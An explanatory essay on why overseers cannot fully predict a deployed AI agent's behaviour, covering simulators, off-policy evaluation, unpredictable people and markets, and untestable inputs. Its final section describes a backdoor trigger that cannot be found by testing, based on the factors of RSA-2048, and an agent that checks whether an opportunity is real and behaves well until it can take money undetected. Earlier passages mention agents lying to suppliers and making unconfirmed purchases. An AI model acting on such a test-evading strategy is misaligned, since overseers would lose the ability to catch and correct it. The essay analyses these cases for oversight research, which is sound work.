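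The same is true of markets. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, which compares ways of predicting agents, classifies the efficient market hypothesis as a prediction from goals. According to this hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, because traders looking for profit would trade on any information that prices left out. This lets us predict that easy profits will be rare, but not which traders will make money. In the furniture maker's negotiation, the budget allows at most $2.00 a hinge. If the supplier will accept anything above $1.50, two competent negotiators will probably agree on a price between these figures, but their goals don't determine the exact price. If a rival's agent also wants the supplier's last 10,000 hinges, at least one of the two agents will fail to get them all.

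### Targets and side effects

Even when all these conditions hold, the forecast covers only the agent's target. The owner of a thermostat can predict the indoor temperature in January but not the heating bill, which depends on how cold it is outside. The furniture maker might be nearly certain of getting 10,000 hinges on time and within budget, but have little idea what the agent will tell suppliers or what other commitments it will make on the company's behalf.

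More capable agents can widen this gap because they have more ways to reach the target. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century. That person might think of cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution. If they trusted the designer, they could still predict that the house would be cool, but they could hardly predict the demand for electricity. In very narrow domains, however, such as noughts and crosses, a program has so few options that people can know them all.

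An overseer can turn a side effect into part of the target by telling the agent to avoid it. The furniture maker can forbid the agent to lie to suppliers, but it can't forbid what it hasn't thought of, and agents sometimes break explicit rules. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In their own customer-service tests, they checked the whole record of each interaction for broken rules, not just the result. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

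Running the policy is particularly useful for predicting side effects that appear in the agent's own outputs. If the agent invents a deadline to pressure a supplier, the furniture maker can read the false claim in a trial run before any supplier does. Having the weights is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards. The supplier might discover the lie months later and refuse to sell to the company again. The agent isn't steering towards or away from that refusal, so the furniture maker can't predict it from the agent's goal and has to rely on what it knows about the supplier.

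## How errors about the world build up over many steps

Suppose the furniture maker wants to replace its purchasing agent with a new model that has never written to a supplier. It can run the new model on any email, but it wants to know how often the model would close a deal. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two main ways to estimate this without deploying the model. One is to build a simulator of the environment from data and run the new policy in it. The other is to take records of a different policy acting in the real environment and give the most weight to those the new policy would have been likely to produce. Both become less reliable as the number of steps grows, for different reasons.

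### Running the policy in a simulator

Suppose the furniture maker has a program that simulates the supplier. Let e be the largest share of probability that the program assigns to the wrong replies at any step, whatever the history. For example, if a real supplier would accept an offer 60% of the time and the program accepts it 61% of the time, the error at that step is 1%. A program with exactly the right odds has an e of zero, even though nobody can predict the next reply.

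Now imagine the agent negotiating with the program and with the real supplier side by side, using the same random numbers for its own choices. The two sets of odds overlap by at least 1 − e, so we can pair up the random draws in such a way that the two replies match with at least that probability. As long as they match, the two histories are identical and the agent's next output is the same in both. The chance that all H replies match is therefore at least (1 − e)^H. The predicted chance of an event can differ from the true chance only because of the runs in which some reply didn't match, so

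|predicted chance − true chance| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

The table gives the largest possible error in the forecast, in percentage points.

| Steps | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 99 |
| 500 | 39 | 99 | 100 |

This is a simple form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They showed that if every probability and payoff in a model is close enough to the truth, the model's forecast of any policy's total or average payoff will be within a chosen margin of the true value. The required accuracy rises with the horizon, but not exponentially. By the formula above, keeping the error below 10 points requires e to be about 0.1% over 100 steps and about 0.01% over 1,000.

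Older proofs of the lemma added a fresh error at every step, so an error of 1 percentage point per step could put a forecast off by 200 points after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much the forecast and the real outcomes still overlap, and found a case that reaches their limit exactly. In the hinge example, suppose the real supplier never breaks off talks, but the program's simulated supplier has a 1% chance of ending them for good at each email. After 100 emails, the program gives a 37% chance that the talks are still going, when the true chance is 100%. The error is smaller for a score that adds up along the way. If the agent earns a point for each step at which the talks are still alive, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error to about 37 points out of 100, because the early steps are still accurate.

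In practice, the overseer doesn't know e, because it is a maximum over all histories, including those that nobody has recorded. Jiang and Li warn that when a model generalises from limited data, its bias is hard to measure from that data. Kearns and Singh could guarantee accuracy because their method tries every action many times in each state it relies on. They assumed that the agent can see the whole state and that there are not too many states. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when the data cover every state and action, the amount of data needed grows with roughly the cube of the horizon. But if the agent's behaviour and the supplier's depend on the whole email thread, every thread is a separate state, and no realistic set of logs could cover them all.

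### Reweighting the records of another policy

The furniture maker also has logs of its old agent negotiating with real suppliers. To use them, it asks how much more or less likely the new agent would have been to produce each logged trajectory. The answer is a ratio of two products of policy and environment terms:

w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π_new(a₂ | h₂) × …] ÷ [π_old(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π_old(a₂ | h₂) × …]

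The same E terms appear above and below the line, so they cancel:

w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) ÷ π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | h₂) ÷ π_old(a₂ | h₂)] × …

Statisticians call w an importance weight. Multiplying each logged outcome by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's results, which is called off-policy evaluation. An overseer who has both agents' network weights can calculate every remaining term without any model of the suppliers.

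For example, suppose the old agent bargained hard in 500 of 1,000 negotiations and closed 250 deals, and bargained softly in the other 500 and closed 450. The new agent would bargain hard 90% of the time. Each hard negotiation therefore counts as 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 negotiations, and each soft one counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The new agent's estimated rate of closing deals is (250 × 1.8 + 450 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 54%. An outsider with the same logs but neither agent's model weights could not calculate this estimate, so access to the weights directly improves the forecast of an outcome here.

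The method assumes that suppliers still respond as they did when the old agent wrote to them, and that the old agent had some chance of producing anything the new one might. If it had none, the ratio is undefined, and *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data can then give only a range. If 30% of the new agent's negotiations would include something the old agent never did, even unlimited logs leave a 30-point range for the new agent's success rate, unless the overseer makes further assumptions.

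### The price of a long horizon

Suppose the old agent chose between two actions at each step with equal odds, and the new agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. A logged trajectory is useful only if the old agent made the new agent's choice at every step. Over 20 steps, this happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. With 10,000 logs, there is a 99% chance that none match, which makes the estimated success rate zero. If one matches and succeeded, its weight of 1,048,576 produces an estimated success rate of about 10,500%. These estimates average out to the right answer, but only over an enormous number of logs. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight so that the estimate can't exceed 100%. With only one matching trajectory, however, the estimate would be 100% if that trajectory succeeded and zero if it failed.

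Logs stay useful for many more steps when the two policies are similar. If the old agent chose between the two actions 50–50 and the new one chooses 60–40, the average squared weight grows by only 4% per step. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives a standard measure of how many logs effectively contribute, called the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the effective sample size of 10,000 logs is about 4,600 at 20 steps, 200 at 100 steps and 4 at 200 steps. Chen and colleagues prove that the average squared weight grows exponentially whenever the ratios at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution.

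Each step a language model takes can also contain many tokens. The probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so comparing two agents' odds of writing ten 200-token emails means multiplying 2,000 ratios. *Stable Asynchrony* notes that small shifts per token can let a few samples dominate the result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the single actions of a model trained for command-line tasks overlapped substantially with those of the model it started from. Two agents this similar at each step can still have very different odds of producing a whole trajectory, which a step-by-step comparison can hide.

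A better formula can't remove the problem in general. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate when the state is the whole history and the estimator assumes nothing else about the environment:

variance per log ≥ sum over steps of the average of (wₜ₋₁² × Vₜ)

Here wₜ₋₁ is the weight accumulated from the agent's outputs before step t, and Vₜ is the variance in the true chance of success due to the environment's next response. In the 20-step example, if the supplier's last reply is equally likely to be a deal or no deal, the estimate from a single negotiation has a variance of at least 2²⁰ × 0.25 = 262,144. Reducing the standard error to 10 percentage points would take about 26 million logged negotiations.

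Jiang and Li's "doubly robust" estimator combines the two approaches by correcting a simulator's forecast with reweighted logs. Even with a perfect forecast of success from every history, it can only reach this lower limit. One of their experiments used records of 22-step exchanges between an agent and potential donors to a charity. Nobody knew how the donors would have responded to a different policy, so Jiang and Li had to test their estimates against a simulator fitted to the same records.

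An overseer with the new policy's weights can run it on any history, but reweighting runs it only on histories in the logs. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that this restriction can matter when agents respond to their whole history in an environment with a hidden state. For any method that runs the policy only on logged histories, the data needed to guarantee an accurate estimate grows faster than any polynomial in the horizon and the other measures of difficulty. Fitting a model of the environment and running the policy on histories generated by the model can avoid this. It works if the true environment is among the candidate models, the logs cover the hidden states well, and either each observation provides enough information about the current state or the old policy ignored its history.

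When neither of the last two conditions holds, even perfect simulators may not help. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives an example in which an agent walks down a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane, and its final lane affects the odds of a reward. The two candidate worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The new policy always continues, but the old one usually passes through a gate at some point, which erases the difference between the worlds.

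The evaluator knows the new policy completely and can simulate both worlds, but has to work out from the logs which one is real. To have a 90% chance of being right, it needs 43 logged episodes when the corridor has 4 steps and 143,982 when it has 24. Seven real runs of the new policy would be enough at either length. Jajoo designed the example as a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how hard typical tasks are. But it shows that complete knowledge of a policy, even with unlimited computing power, can't replace missing information about the world.

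*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) partly avoids this problem by reweighting the states that an agent visits instead of whole trajectories. In its example, an agent moves around a circle. The old policy usually steps clockwise and the new one anticlockwise, so their long trajectories look very different. Yet both policies spend the same share of their time at each point, so the ratio of their action probabilities at a single step is enough to correct the estimate of average reward, however long the walk.

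This method assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the new policy has a single long-run pattern of visits, and that the old policy visited every state. These assumptions might suit an agent that restocks the same warehouse every day, but not a negotiation in which each reply depends on the whole thread. In such a negotiation no state ever recurs, so the ratio for a state becomes the ratio for the trajectory that led to it.

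### Estimates for language-model agents

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on agents that answered questions, ran simulated science experiments, did household tasks in a text game and shopped on a mock website. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The study compared each method's ranking of several versions of an agent with the versions' real scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the method got the order right, and −1 means it got the order exactly reversed.

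Plain importance sampling averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank worse agents above better ones. Weighted importance sampling averaged +0.48, but the researchers attribute its positive results to ties between numbers too small for the computer to store. Running the agents in a learned simulator averaged +0.82. Most of the comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, made by mixing in increasing amounts of random action, so they were probably easier to rank than rival products would be. An overseer also can't learn from a correct ranking how often the best agent will succeed.

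*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) makes more modest use of logs, from 23 sessions. It treats each turn as a separate decision about which tool and style the coach should use, and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run results. This keeps the weights manageable but leaves out how advice in one turn changes what the user does later.

### When errors stay small

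The limit of 63 points at 100 steps is a worst case, and many simulators with a 1% error will do far better. Lecture notes by Jamieson give the simulation lemma as an exact equation instead of a limit. For a fixed number of steps, it becomes

true chance − predicted chance = sum over steps of the average of Σₒ [E(o | h, a) − Ê(o | h, a)] × V(o)

Ê stands for the simulator's odds, V(o) is the true chance of success after response o, and the average is over histories from the simulator. An error therefore matters only if it changes the chance of success. Suppose that in 30% of replies the program quotes $2.05 when a real supplier would have quoted $2.03. The general limit after ten replies is 97 points, but the forecast will hardly change if a two-cent difference rarely decides a deal.

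Errors can also cancel, because they can be positive or negative. If each of 100 steps shifts the forecast by 0.6 points, the total error is 60 points when every shift is in the same direction, and typically about 6 when the directions are random and independent. But a program that is slightly too agreeable in every email will push the forecast the same way each time.

Choosing an agent by its score in the simulator also makes the simulator's errors less likely to cancel out. If the furniture maker tests 50 agents in the simulator and keeps the best, it may pick one that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planning software can exploit a model's errors in this way and favour plans that would never work in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing a policy in the simulator can be up to twice the limit on the error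 in evaluating a fixed policy.

Errors also stay small when later steps undo them. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the simulated talks never resume once they break down. If broken talks instead had a 20% chance of resuming at each step, the program would never have more than about 5% of negotiations stalled, so its error would stay below 5 points however many steps it simulates.

For quantities such as prices, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule based on L, the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference. If each step adds an error of at most e, now measured in cents, the total after H steps is at most

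e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

Suppose the program's prediction of each new price is off by up to one cent. If both sides keep splitting the difference, so that each step halves any earlier error (L = 0.5), the total error never reaches two cents. If each step can enlarge earlier errors by 10% (L = 1.1), the upper bound on the total error after 50 steps is more than $11, which is useless for a hinge that costs about $2.

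A simulator's design can help limit this buildup of errors. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) explains that a program that rereads all its earlier predictions keeps every past mistake in its input. Carrying forward one compressed summary instead can make old errors fade, under certain assumptions. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes errors that build up inside a model from those that grow in the real world, where an action changes what happens next. Even if a simulator's errors fade, a mistake in dealing with a real supplier can still lead to further problems.

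An agent can also bring trajectories back together by changing course, like a driver who takes another street to the airport. If one supplier stops replying, the purchasing agent can write to another, so a forecast that was wrong about the first supplier may still be right about whether the hinges arrive. But the agent can't take back a contract it has signed or a budget it has told a supplier, so an error in forecasting either event stays in the forecast to the end.

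## Why people, markets and institutions cannot be copied or replayed

The argument's third premise is that nobody can copy or replay the environment. At least five separate obstacles prevent this, and more money or effort would remove only some of them.

| Obstacle | Would more money or effort remove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fully measure the starting state | Partly. Better records help, but they can't include events that haven't happened yet |
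| Small differences grow | Yes if errors of every size grow at the same rate, but only up to a point if the smallest grow fastest |
| Each history happens only once | No for a single case, though experiments can measure an average over many cases |
| People adapt to the system | Only by predicting their reaction or by putting the system to use |
| Many copies of one policy act at once | Mostly, if somebody thinks of the situation in advance |

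### Starting states that nobody can fully measure

To copy a supplier, the furniture maker would need a record of everything that could affect the supplier's replies, including its stock, its other orders and what the sales manager remembers about earlier customers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of how well detailed records predict what happens to families. In this test, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used the same data to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, such as school grades and eviction. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, with 12,942 variables for each family from interviews, tests and home visits up to the time the child was nine. The teams also saw the real outcomes for half of the families.

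Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 was no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 was perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth.

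To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error is a model's error in estimating the average outcome for people with a particular record. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, which no model can predict without more information.

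A longer survey could have captured some of the missing information. A girl given the pseudonym Lola had an elderly neighbour who looked after her before school, and grandparents whose address got her into a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 out of 4, and she got 3.75. But no survey at age nine could have recorded what happened later to Charles, also a pseudonym, who attended an online school. In the term when the study measured his grades, he was doing his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there.

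Adding questions also makes learning harder, because fewer people share any given set of answers. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with much more data. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some could use government records on the whole population, including about 6 million people in that age group. The best model built on these records found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked did have one. The best model built on a survey, with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, found 66%, and 91% of the people it picked had a child. Births were more common in the survey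 sample, which made the task easier, but the records model did no better when both models made predictions for the same people.

Much of the survey's advantage over the government data came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. Adding more people to the government data would not have made up for the lack of those answers, since the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people. In the contest, held in 2024, a language model trained on descriptions of people's lives scored slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

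Sivak and colleagues also simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, relationship, intentions, and chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A forecaster who knew everything except how chance would turn out still missed between 1% and 17% of the people who had a child, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model missed 34%, so this kind of chance explains only part of its failure. Missing information, imperfect methods and chance elsewhere in people's lives must account for the rest.

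These contests involved forecasts over several years, but the hinges are due in six weeks. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods and when a past outcome is a good guide to the next one. The Dutch results also suggest that the furniture maker might learn more by asking the sales manager about the company's plans than by collecting thousands of facts about it.

### Small differences that grow

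A nearly exact record of the starting state isn't enough to replay events if small errors grow quickly. The weather is the best-studied example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

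The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that, as a result, halving the error in the starting measurements added five days to a forecast, halving it again added two and a half, the next halving added one and a quarter, and so on. Even in principle, no improvement in the measurements could then add more than ten days. If errors of every size doubled at the same rate, each halving would add the same five days, and better measurements could keep extending the forecast.

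Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from records of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere to bring GraphCast's forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments, about as large as the usual errors in such records, reduced the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a more precise run with 61 starting times, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

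Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the adjusted starting states required knowing what the weather would do next. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The results still suggest that better measurements could extend large-scale forecasts well beyond two weeks, if anyone can make them.

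Learned weather models, however, may lack the effect behind Lorenz's limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. They tested versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

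A stand-in for the environment can therefore forecast better because it leaves out detail. This helps an overseer who wants to know the general direction of steel prices. It is less useful for finding out whether one badly worded email could end a negotiation, because the stand-in may lack the process by which a small event has a large effect.

### A single history

Whatever anyone measures, each negotiation happens only once. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called the resulting difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. For a single supplier, the effect of bargaining hard is

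effect = result if the agent bargains hard − result if it bargains softly

and nobody can ever observe both terms for the same supplier at the same moment.

The furniture maker could instead write to 200 similar suppliers, assign a hard bargainer to 100 of them at random, and compare the two groups. This would estimate the average effect, but not the effect on any particular supplier.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to rerunning a small market. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned people to these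 eight groups, which all started with zero downloads.

The experiment had two runs. In the first, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, the people who could see download counts also saw the most popular songs at the top. In both runs, a song's share of downloads differed more between the eight groups that saw the counts than between groups that didn't. The differences were larger in the second run, where popularity was easier to see. Songs that did best among people choosing without the counts rarely did badly in the eight groups, and the worst songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

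Some variation would have occurred anyway, because the groups were small. *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports a total of 6,626 downloads in the eight groups during the first run, or about 17 per song in each group. The researchers therefore needed to compare the groups with people who chose alone. Each person could take part only once, so the experiment replayed the market with similar people instead of the same ones.

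The researchers conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That holds for general knowledge about the groups, which were alike on average. Someone who knew each visitor's exact tastes and order of arrival might have predicted the winners, but no record company has that information. The researchers also expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

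### People who adapt to the system

The calculations so far assume that the odds of each reply to a particular email are the same whichever agent the furniture maker uses. But suppliers may also respond to the agent's general way of bargaining once they have seen enough of it. If the agent answers every quote with an offer about 14% lower, such as $1.80 for a quote of $2.10, suppliers who deal with it regularly can start quoting $2.45 to get the $2.10 they wanted. The furniture maker could not predict this from its older records.

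The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using past data to estimate how households and firms behaved, then using those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so the estimates might no longer hold when the policy changes. Reweighting an old agent's logs has the same problem, because the E terms no longer cancel if suppliers treat the new agent differently.

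Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of this for predictive models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of customers and outcomes that results when the bank uses the model. The model's performative risk is

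PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the model's error on one case. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is the same whichever model the developer chooses, so old data can show how well a new model would do. Here, each model produces its own distribution, and the bank has no data from D(θ) until it uses the model.

A coin-tossing example from the same paper can be adapted to show the effect. Suppose 70% of customers repay when the bank forecasts a 50% chance of repayment. Each 10 points the bank adds to its forecast lowers their interest rate enough to raise the true chance by 2 points. The bank raises its forecast to 70% to match its old data, but 74% of customers now repay. It retrains the model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% repay. The forecasts approach 75%, where the forecast and the true chance are equal. Perdomo and colleagues call a model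 at that point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that results from its forecasts would not change it.

The stable forecast doesn't have the smallest error. If the bank forecast an 83% chance of repayment, about 77% of customers would repay, and the average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188). The forecast would be too high, but it would make loans cheaper, which would make customers more alike and so easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning how people behave and steering them towards behaviour that suits the model.

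*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the music experiment, tested whether false information could steer a market. It inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the result to some of its 12,207 participants. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable forecast if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on people and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise, the forecasts may never settle. For instance, a navigation app might predict that a road will be clear, fill it with drivers, then predict a jam there and empty it again.

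People's reactions therefore don't rule out accurate forecasts in principle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions with a strong form of calibration are performatively stable, so a forecast can change the outcome and still be right about it. But that forecast is hard to find before anyone has used the system. An overseer has to either guess how people will react, perhaps using language models that imitate them, or try the system on real people.

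A forecast can affect what people do only if someone sees it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad when it says that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. The effect also depends on how much influence the model's user has, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power when the user is a platform. A furniture maker buying 10,000 hinges has almost no influence on how steel companies set prices, but a company whose agent negotiates for a million firms might have a lot.

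### Many copies of one policy

When a company runs many copies of one policy, an unusual event can make them all do the same thing at once and overload something they share. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. During a larger power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. The delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over so that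 they could return to their depots in waves.

Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It also explained that a car waits until a remote worker deals with its request. Waymo's earlier account gave no figures for the delays, but *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

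A backlog like this can form even if every car works as designed. Suppose there are 800 cars and the remote workers can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car asks for help every 20 minutes, the workers get 40 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. If an outage makes each moving car ask every five minutes, the workers get 160 requests a minute at first, and the queue grows until half the cars are stopped. The 400 cars still moving then make 80 requests a minute, which the workers can just keep up with, but each stopped car waits five minutes for an answer. A test with one car would not reveal the problem, because that car would always get an answer immediately.

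Copies can also fail together. If 829 unrelated drivers each had a 1% chance of getting stuck each day, about eight would get stuck on a typical day. If 829 cars ran the same software and a condition that occurs on 1% of days stopped all of them, the daily average would be the same, but every car would get stuck on those days and none would on the rest.

Overseers could mostly overcome this obstacle with enough resources. Waymo knows when its cars ask for help and how many people are available to answer, so it could test a surge of requests without simulating the whole city. Holding the weights is particularly useful for such a test because an overseer can run as many copies as it plans to deploy. But somebody has to work out what kind of surge to test. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so a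 test that varied only the number of requests would have left out part of the real event.

### Averages over many people

Outcomes that nobody can predict for one person are often easy to predict for a large group. Suppose each of 1,000 similar suppliers has a 70% chance of agreeing to a deal, and their decisions are independent. The furniture maker can't tell which ones will agree, but there is a 95% chance that the share will be between 67% and 73%. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about families, that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when the people in it vary widely.

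General patterns can be predictable too. In both runs of the music experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight groups than among people choosing alone. A ninth group would very probably have had a few runaway hits as well, though nobody could have known which songs they would be. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that learned climate models can closely reproduce the main climate statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on. They can do this without predicting the weather on any particular day decades ahead.

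Averages are less reliable when one event affects many cases. If the price of steel jumps, many suppliers may refuse at once. Among 1,000 suppliers, a correlation of only 0.05 between any two suppliers' decisions raises the standard error of the share who agree from about 1.4 percentage points to about 10. Writing to 10,000 suppliers would hardly reduce it. The average can also drift as suppliers get used to the agent.

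Access to the agent's weights is more useful for predicting the average of many deals than for predicting a single deal, because the luck of individual negotiations averages out but the agent's policy affects them all. In the earlier example, where a hard bargainer closes 50% of deals and a soft one 90%, running the policy removed only about 17% of the uncertainty about one deal. With 1,000 independent suppliers and an agent that treats them all the same way, an outsider can say only that the share who agree will be close to either 50% or 90%. The overseer can run the agent to find out which, as long as it already knows how suppliers respond to each style. A furniture maker that needs one delivery from one supplier benefits much less, because its result still depends on that supplier's decision.

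## Situations the overseer cannot construct as tests

The argument's first premise covers only inputs the overseer can construct, and the overseer cannot construct some inputs even when somebody has thought of them.

Some situations would take too much computing to construct. For example, a bank can sign a message with a digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The furniture maker can't show its agent a payment confirmation with a valid signature unless the bank signs one.

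Other inputs describe events that haven't happened yet. The furniture maker can invent a news report about next year's steel market, but the real report will contain details that nobody can predict, and the agent's response may depend on them. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of how an AI would behave if somebody had really cured cancer. He adds that overseers can obtain only a few of some other inputs, such as tasks that take many months to finish.

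An overseer may also be unable to convince an AI that it has real power to act. Suppose the furniture maker wants to know what its agent would do with unrestricted control of the company's bank account. It can set up a fake account, but this is a good test only if the agent believes the account is real. Handing over the real account would answer the question, but the company might lose its money.

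### A trigger that nobody can produce

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a deliberately simple example of an input that would take too much computation to produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but nobody is publicly known to have found the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano imagines a model that checks every input for these factors and behaves well unless it finds them, in which case it behaves badly.

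Developers can look for bad behaviour with adversarial training, in which a second program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers train the model to do better on them. Here the search would fail even if the second program understood exactly how the model worked, because it would have to factor the number to produce the trigger. The model would therefore pass every test, but if somebody later published the factors, anyone could make it misbehave by pasting them into a message.

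The example illustrates a general limit on testing. Let T be the set of all histories that an overseer can produce before deployment, and suppose that two policies satisfy

π₁(a | h) = π₂(a | h) for every output a and every history h in T

No test can distinguish these policies, yet they may behave completely differently on histories outside T. To predict what a policy will do there, the overseer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers trained it or an inspection of its weights.

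Critics can reply that the trigger is contrived. A detector that never fires during training doesn't improve the model's score, so it isn't obvious why training would produce one.

A real opportunity to act against the overseer could be hard for the overseer to fake and easy for the agent to check. An agent with a real bank account could pay a supplier a few dollars and see whether the receipt, the bank statement and the supplier's next email agree. To stage this, an overseer would have to forge all three so that they matched. The agent wouldn't need a special detector for tests. If it wanted the money and could work out when it would get away with taking it, it would behave well until a real chance came.

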